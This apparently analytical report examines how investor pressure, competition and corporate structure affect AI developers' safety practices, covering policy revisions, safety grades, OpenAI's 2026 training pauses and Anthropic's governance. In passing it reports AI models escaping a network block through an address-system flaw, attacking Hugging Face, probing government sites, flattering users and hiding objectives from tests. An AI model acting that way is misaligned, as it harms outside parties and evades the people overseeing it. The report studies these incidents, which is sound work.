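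OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. That could be partly true. A program can try thousands of attacks on a model overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. But automated tests mostly look for problems people have already thought of, and a week of testing would miss unexpected problems that take a tester two months to find.

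An OpenAI update to GPT-4o in the same month shows more clearly how developers make such decisions, because the company published an account of its mistake. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a trial showed that users liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block future launches. The pressure in this case came from a measure of customer approval, and the company's stated policy improved afterward.

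Google made a similar compromise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental. It delayed disclosure, but may have finished its tests on time. Still, the episode suggests that competition can strain a developer's safety practice even when the developer does not depend on venture investors.

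### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Most leading developers publish a policy stating which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before training or releasing a model that has them. Successive versions of these policies are easier to compare than testing periods because they are public. Between October 2024 and April 2025, three developers added language that ties their own precautions to what other companies do.

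| Developer | Version | What the policy said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
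| Anthropic | February 2026 | Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No clause on rivals. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | No clause on rivals. |
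| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. |

These clauses assume that one company's caution achieves less once another has released an equally dangerous model. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's product, withholding a second product prevents few attacks. The argument has some force, but every company in a race could use it to justify following the least careful one. OpenAI's conditions are meant to limit this. If each company had to stay a little safer than the one it was responding to, standards could still fall, but no company could use the clause to set lower standards than the others.

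Conditional promises can also discourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last because each firm knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too. A company makes that threat more believable by announcing it in advance. The clauses show that developers consider their competitors when they set safety rules, but they don't show that any developer has lowered a safeguard.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further, changing the company's earlier commitment to stop if it could not make a model adequately safe. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy would therefore not require Anthropic to stop alone if it were in second place. In exchange, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals. Jared Kaplan,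 its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

Kaplan's explanation is direct evidence that competition affected the policy. The role of investors is less clear. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, but no public evidence shows that any investor in the round asked for the change. At the time, the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because regulators may hold them to their promises.

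An earlier, smaller change coincided more closely with a launch. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model it released under that standard. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since it is very hard to protect against a determined employee with access to the systems, but Anthropic changed it just before having to meet it.

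Some revisions strengthened safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked, but Google added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several also released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition had not stopped these companies from spending on precautions, even though the harm would fall almost entirely on outsiders.

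### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which compares developers. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on eight companies, covering 35 indicators in six areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of eight outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

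| Company | Grade | Score | Main source of money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | Parent company |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | Outside investors |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 | Outside investors |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | Its own profits |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | Parent investment firm |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 | Parent company |

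The four companies that rely on outside investors average 1.82 for safety, and the other four average 1.30. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on investors were the main cause of poor safety practice. But it doesn't show that investors improve safety, because people worried about the dangers of AI founded both Anthropic and OpenAI, and three of the five lowest scores belong to Chinese companies, which may have different disclosure habits. With only eight companies, one or two can also change the result.

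The grades reflect what a company publishes as well as what it does. No company earned more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than in the July 2025 edition, but the indicators and the panel had changed, so the two editions are weak evidence of a trend. The December grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and the incidents that led OpenAI to stop training in 2026.

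### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed share sale

Competitive pressure did not stop OpenAI from slowing its own development twice in the summer and fall of 2026. On August 18 it announced that it had interrupted some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

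刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's pause in frontier model training had lasted two weeks and that some work had since resumed, though the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was also adding a system meant to flag suspicious behavior within 30 minutes. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a substantial demand for a company short of chips. The pause itself may have been less of a burden, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said that only later ones would be affected.

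Altman also wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime," according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Skeptics quoted by 刘 suspected that the pause was marketing or a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety pause from a technical one. The monitoring costs and the attack on Hugging Face make the company's account more believable, but it may still have had mixed motives.

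The next pause covered the training of OpenAI's latest models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that it ended on October 1 after 11 days, which would put its start on September 20. The article also reported that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to get around a block and reach outside services. The public learned of the pause about five days after it began, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted OpenAI's promise to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The company expected to have to pause again.

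Both pauses followed incidents. They show that a developer will slow down somewhat when a danger has become visible and lawmakers are asking questions, as they were by September. They are weaker evidence that a developer will take precautions against an accident that has not happened yet. Eleven days is also about 3 percent of a year, and a leading company can usually delay that long without losing its position.

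OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Altman told Fortune on September 11 that the company would not list in 2026 because, with "everything happening with safety," it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public." Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also reported Altman's argument that the company had to be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list and was happy to wait if safety required it.

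Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. The New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was leaning toward a listing in 2027. A major consideration then was that shares in SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, had jumped and then quickly fallen after its listing. Ma adds that markets were still unsettled in September. A company that already had financial reasons to wait gave up less by delaying for the sake of safety. Postponing a listing improves safety only if managers use their freedom from public shareholders to take precautions that those shareholders would have resisted.

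Private money probably made the delay easier. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter was $12.3 billion, and at that rate the investment would cover nearly nine quarters of losses. A startup with ten months of cash could not have made the same decision so calmly. But the money came with conditions. Amazon was to pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only later, and The Information reported that a public listing was one of the events that could trigger that payment. OpenAI's investors also wanted faster growth. Revenue rose 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, and 刘 cites reports that this disappointed some of them because Anthropic was growing much faster.

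Anthropic's case fits poorly with the idea that plentiful private money leads companies to wait, because the company already had large cash reserves when it applied to sell shares to the public. Such reserves allow a developer to delay a share sale or a product, but its managers may not want to.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company added that, with AI now contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." The risk section was 93 pages long, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus.

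Other passages explain how this could happen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out a warning that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a model with hidden aims could undermine the work meant to detect them. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives from some tests. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes tests before release less reliable. Testing can therefore get worse even if a developer spends as much time and money on it as before.

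Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. An article on the website The State of AI points out that managers also have an incentive to be accurate, because they can be liable for what a prospectus tells buyers, which was not true of the company's earlier warnings. The prospectus warning is best read as a considered statement that the risk is real. It does not show that safety measures have already fallen behind, or that investors caused the problem.

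Competition is easier to find in the document. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, a process that might outpace its safeguards. In September the company had promised independent evaluators the kind of permanent access employees have. In Mowshowitz's reading, it will do that whatever its rivals do, but most of its other proposals for slowing down depend on the rest of the industry acting too. The State of AI also cites Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and later resigned. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. One former employee's judgment is limited evidence, though it matches Kaplan's explanation for the weaker policy.

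### Evidence from airlines, workplaces and nursing homes

Researchers can study older industries more rigorously, because accidents and injuries there are common enough to count. Trout drew on such work to argue that low profits go with poor safety. In the best-known airline study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. After adjusting for how much each airline flew and other differences, she compared its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) with its accidents in the following year. Margins 5 percentage points higher went with roughly 5 percent fewer accidents. The link was strongest among smaller airlines and hard to detect among the largest.

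Financial trouble might have caused airlines to spend less on maintenance and training, but poor management could also have caused both low profits and accidents. Rose used the previous year's profits, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the losses. The nearest AI equivalent to a small, struggling airline is a startup about to run out of money. A developer can lose billions of dollars a quarter and still have plenty to spend on safety if investors keep funding it, so an operating loss is a poor sign of financial distress in this industry.

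Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied the pressure on listed companies to meet financial analysts' profit forecasts, because a company's share price often falls if it misses them. Using American government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011, they compared companies that only just met forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year when the company just met its forecast, against one in 27 otherwise, a difference of about 12 percent. Companies that just met forecasts also gave employees more work and cut optional spending, which makes it plausible that pressure to meet forecasts led to more injuries. The study cannot prove this, because the close years did not occur at random.

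Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them after several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) used government survey data to compare injury rates before and after these funds bought publicly traded American companies, with similar workplaces that had not been sold as a control group. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent after the buyouts and stayed lower. The study found no such fall when funds bought companies that were already private. This suggests that the improvement came more from escaping stock market pressure for short-term results than from any special skill of the new owners.

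In nursing homes, the same kind of owner had the opposite effect. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, studied 128 deals covering 1,674 American homes. Sicker patients might have chosen the homes that funds owned, which would have skewed a direct comparison. Because people tend to pick a home nearby, the researchers instead compared patients whose closest suitable home belonged to a private equity fund with patients whose closest suitable home did not. Among Medicare patients staying for a short time, going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of dying within 90 days by about 10 percent, or an estimated 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years. The most likely cause is that homes cut the time nursing staff spent with patients after a buyout.

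The difference between these two results probably depends largely on who bears the financial loss when people are harmed. An employer with many injuries loses working time and pays higher insurance premiums, so an owner who plans to hold the company for five years can profit from reducing injuries. A nursing home receives much of its money from the government at set rates. Patients and their families can seldom judge its care in advance, and a death may cost the owner little. Caskey and Ozel's results also fit this explanation, since there were more extra injuries where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its claims.

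If the same holds for AI, patient investors would help most with harms that eventually cost the developer money, such as unreliable answers that drive business customers away. They would help much less with harms that outsiders suffer and cannot trace to a particular model. The buyout study somewhat supports Altman's view that staying private leaves more room for safety, but only for dangers that would cost OpenAI money before its owners plan to sell.

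The owners also have different powers. A private equity fund normally controls the companies it buys and can replace their managers, while a venture fund usually holds a minority stake and Anthropic's suppliers mostly have no votes. Effects of 10 or 15 percent on common injuries do not show how ownership changes the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, because a company can reduce everyday accidents while neglecting a rare one. Caskey and Ozel's finding is the easiest to apply to a newly listed developer. Anthropic's shareholders cannot easily remove its managers, but its staff own a lot of stock and its share price will affect how cheaply it can raise more money. Its managers may therefore be most tempted to postpone expensive testing in a quarter when revenue is just short of the forecast.

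## Can a company's structure protect safety decisions from its investors?

A developer can limit its investors' influence by giving them fewer votes, capping their profits or changing what its directors may consider. OpenAI has tried all three since 2019, while Anthropic relies mainly on how it divides votes. Both are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

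### OpenAI's first structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and donations would not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

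On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main supplier of computing power, offered them jobs. The dismissal also put at risk a sale in which many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following pressure from staff and investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

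An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so investors were not overruling a safety decision. Still, directors with full legal control could not sustain a decision that staff, investors and the main supplier all opposed. A board that tried to stop a profitable release could face the same opposition. It might do better if it gave staff a clear safety reason, which the board in 2023 never did.

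### What OpenAI's investors asked for

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not remove its profit caps within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had itself given investors' wishes as a reason for restructuring in December 2024, when it wrote that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

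The plan OpenAI published that month would have removed the caps, put a new public benefit corporation in charge of the business, and turned the nonprofit into a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Critics asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it. Three Nobel laureates signed their letter, *Not for Private Gain*, according to Weiss.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the state hired its own lawyers and financial adviser for the review, which lasted more than a year. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025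 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which replaced the capped stakes with ordinary ones, on October 28, 2025.

Investors therefore got uncapped shares, but the nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money that December. The funding conditions convincingly explain why the caps ended. They explain less about the plan to end nonprofit control, since investors went ahead without that change. State officials with no money in the company obtained terms that OpenAI had not originally offered.

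The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In return it received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant could lead the foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive, because every $100 billion added to the company's value makes its 26 percent stake worth $26 billion more.

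### The conditions set by Delaware and California

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's approval to change its mission, be sold, or create new shares that would let others elect directors.

OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security issues. Suppose delaying a model would cost OpenAI $5 billion in profit. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the loss to shareholders. They might still argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to stay ahead of less careful rivals and so fulfill its mission. The rule also doesn't cover matters such as lobbying, where Not For Private Gain identifies similar conflicts between profit and mission.

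The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. Not For Private Gain calls the committee's approval right the most important improvement on the original plan. It also notes that a document setting out the committee's powers is not public.

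The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation to give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the foundation's own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the larger changes. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court before a change takes effect, but not the power to veto it.

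OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent, but it could ask for different terms. A governance scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure lowered the price of its shares in a future sale, he would not be surprised to see the company do so.

The greatest weakness is that the foundation and the company share most of their directors, who are supposed to supervise themselves when they meet as the foundation's board. The states required annual training on the two sets of duties and gave OpenAI one year to separate the boards slightly. Delaware asked for at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He observes the company's board without a vote, so his appointment met Delaware's condition.

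California's wording is stricter. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors would have had to give up a company seat. Not For Private Gain took the condition to mean two separate directors in total, which Kolter and Christiano would satisfy. Under either reading, the two boards still overlap heavily. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, were joining both boards.

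### Going to court over a company's mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was only about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise or how far a donor can hold a nonprofit to its original purpose.

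The public has even less power to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, a stake that many investors could hold. But shareholders would often gain if the directors released a dangerous model to raise profits. Members of the public at risk from the model could not sue to enforce the balancing duty, although they could sue under other laws if they were injured.

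A shareholder who sued would probably find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Both a three-month delay and an immediate release could meet that standard. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. The few listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were far smaller and offer little guidance.

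OpenAI's public purpose has stronger legal protection than Anthropic's because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. An attorney general could sue the foundation's directors for neglecting the mission if they let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent that would give a state official the same role.

### Anthropic's shares and board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust with up to five trustees, elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. For its share listing in November 2026, Anthropic combined this arrangement with a special vote for its founders, set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

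| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
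| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the directors whom the trust does not elect. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders keep their 50.1 percent of this vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share expires once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

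As Ortutay explains, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the general vote elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Some reports count this seat as a fourth controlled by the trust, but the trust has less control over it than over the three it elects by itself.

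Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but companies controlled by a single shareholder are exempt. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because the trust elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

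*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's seats on the seven-seat board was empty in early October, before the listing. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If that rule survived the listing and the seat stayed empty, he would have the deciding vote whenever the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three.

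Other shareholders may also be able to remove the trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard that would let a large enough majority of shareholders override the trustees. The trust's designers planned for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the trustees now have less to fear from outside investors, but more from the managers and staff they are meant to supervise. The agreement governing the trust is not public, so its exact limits are hard to judge.

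### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that would earn $10 billion over the next six months, but the trustees think it needs six more months of testing. The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They can put their case to the three directors they elect and replace any who refuse to support it.

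That would give the trustees three votes out of seven. If the other three elected directors sided with the managers, the seventh director would decide. With that director's support, the board could vote four to three to order the delay, and could dismiss the chief executive if he ignored it. Without it, the release would go ahead, and the trust could not replace the seventh director unless the nominating committee agreed. The founders could not vote out the trust's three directors in an ordinary shareholder election, but if Mowshowitz is right, they could still overrule the trust with the employees' help.

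Even this assumes that the question reaches the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's board to make the final decision on a risky release. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both.

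If the managers wanted to wait and outside investors wanted the $10 billion, the investors could not outvote the founders, and strategic partners with Class N shares would have no vote. They could sell their shares, or a supplier might withhold funding if Anthropic missed a target, but none of them could replace the managers. The investors' best chance would be a split among the founders, because Class A shareholders would then decide the general vote.

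Anthropic's structure therefore does more to shield careful managers from investor pressure than to protect the public when the managers themselves are impatient. The managers also have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $400 million.

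At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the Safety and Security Committee wanted six more months of testing, it could stop the release without replacing any directors, which is a much more direct power than the trust has. To get past the committee, Altman's allies would have to persuade the foundation's board to weaken it or change its members. Weakening it would require notifying California. The agreement made Kolter the committee's first chair but did not guarantee how long he would keep the post. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

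OpenAI's investors have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove company directors, though shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation held 26 percent of the votes and opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds. On a board of nine, they could then remove three directors in a year. Investors could use this power to punish directors who favored delay, but the foundation would choose the replacements.

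### Weiss's case against special structures

Weiss doubts that arrangements like these protect the public, partly because anyone who controls something the company needs has informal power over its directors. The events of November 2023 are strong evidence for this. The most effective threat came from employees, and share classes designed to restrain investors do nothing to restrain them. Anthropic's large cash reserves make its directors harder to threaten with a loss of funding, but the company would still struggle if its researchers left.

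The states' intervention in 2025 suggests the opposite. Jennings's and Bonta's jobs did not depend on OpenAI's success, and they could go to court whatever its investors wanted. Outsiders seem best able to resist pressure when their power comes from the law and they would keep their jobs if the company lost money. But they can be slow. The states took more than a year to review one restructuring, while a board may have to decide on a release within days.

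Weiss also separates two reasons managers make unsafe decisions. They may have a conflict of interest, in which case independent outsiders can help. Or they may fail to recognize a danger, and outsiders who know less about the technology could do worse. This objection is fairly weak for OpenAI's committee, since Kolter is a machine-learning professor and Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged people to judge developers by behavior they can check from outside.

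Anthropic's trust is weaker on this point. Its four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have broad experience of institutions and risk, but none made his career in AI safety research. Christiano, one of the trust's first members, left in 2024 for a government post. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust can still choose directors with AI safety expertise, and trustees who mainly appoint others need less technical knowledge than a committee that decides on releases.

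Weiss argues that profit caps make investors less willing to give up money now for a larger reward later, because they have less to gain from the company's growth. That could make them oppose safety work whose benefits take years to arrive. But a cap can also discourage dangerous gambles. In the earlier example, a fund could either triple its $10 million for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by fifty. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $50 million on average. Capping returns at 20 times the investment lowers that to $20 million, so the fund would prefer the certain $30 million. A cap of 100 times, like OpenAI's first one, would not change the choice. OpenAI never published the full details of its caps and then removed them, so there is little evidence of how they affected its conduct. Their removal shows how hard it is to keep a cap when a company needs large sums from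 investors who can put their money elsewhere.

Caps also do little to restrain strategic investors, who can profit by selling things to the developer. Microsoft could earn money from OpenAI's cloud spending however low the cap on its investment returns. Broadcom's chip lease with Anthropic is worth more than a hundred times the shares it bought, so removing the votes from those shares, or even capping their value, would barely change Broadcom's interest in Anthropic's growth.

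Weiss's argument about ordinary companies is partly persuasive. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation can spend money on safety or delay a product if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. A board that feared lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers could easily justify six months of testing. Weiss adds that investors in startups seldom sue directors, because it would damage their reputation in Silicon Valley. Directors of a listed company such as Anthropic have less of this protection, because many of its shareholders have no such reputation to lose.

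Public benefit status matters more when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price. OpenAI's mission-only rule forbids its directors from putting profit before safety, whereas the discretion Weiss describes only allows directors to choose safety.

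He also warns that unusual structures can drive away the money and talent that responsible developers need. OpenAI's experience supports this, since investors made its restructuring a condition of their funding. However, buyers paid well over $100 billion for Anthropic shares that gave them almost no control. Shares with limited votes are also common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors may accept losing control more readily than losing profits, which would make voting arrangements easier for other developers to copy than profit caps.

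### Founder-controlled developers and Google

A founder who controls an AI developer can ignore impatient investors without the help of a trust or a nonprofit. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could delay a model for a year even if every other shareholder objected, but they also couldn't stop him from releasing it early. A company's public purpose gives little protection if the person it is meant to restrain can remove it. Elon Musk launched xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC later reported that it had dropped that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which he also controls.

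Google DeepMind is part of a listed company whose two founders still hold about half the votes, and it depends on that company for money, chips, staff and permission to release products. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure to guard against misuse of powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. DeepMind's safety decisions therefore rest with Google's managers and directors, who have the broad discretion Weiss describes but no special duty to use it for the public's benefit.

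The Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind close to OpenAI, and xAI and Meta much lower. A developer can evidently do about as well as OpenAI without a special structure, although people concerned about AI risk founded both OpenAI and DeepMind. The low scores of xAI and Meta suggest that freedom from investors does little for safety unless those who have it want to use it for that purpose.

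## Could developers agree to slow down together?

Managers who can ignore their investors still have to worry about rivals. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful company without making an accident much less likely. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they would accept a slower pace if others did too, but American competition law may forbid such an agreement.

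### Why a developer may refuse to slow down alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for $200 billion in profit. If they move at the same pace, they split it equally. If only one slows down, the faster company gets $150 billion and the slower one $50 billion. Racing also risks a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. The chance is zero if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. The table shows each company's average profit in billions of dollars.

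| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 120 |
| **A races** | A 120, B 40 | A 60, B 60 |

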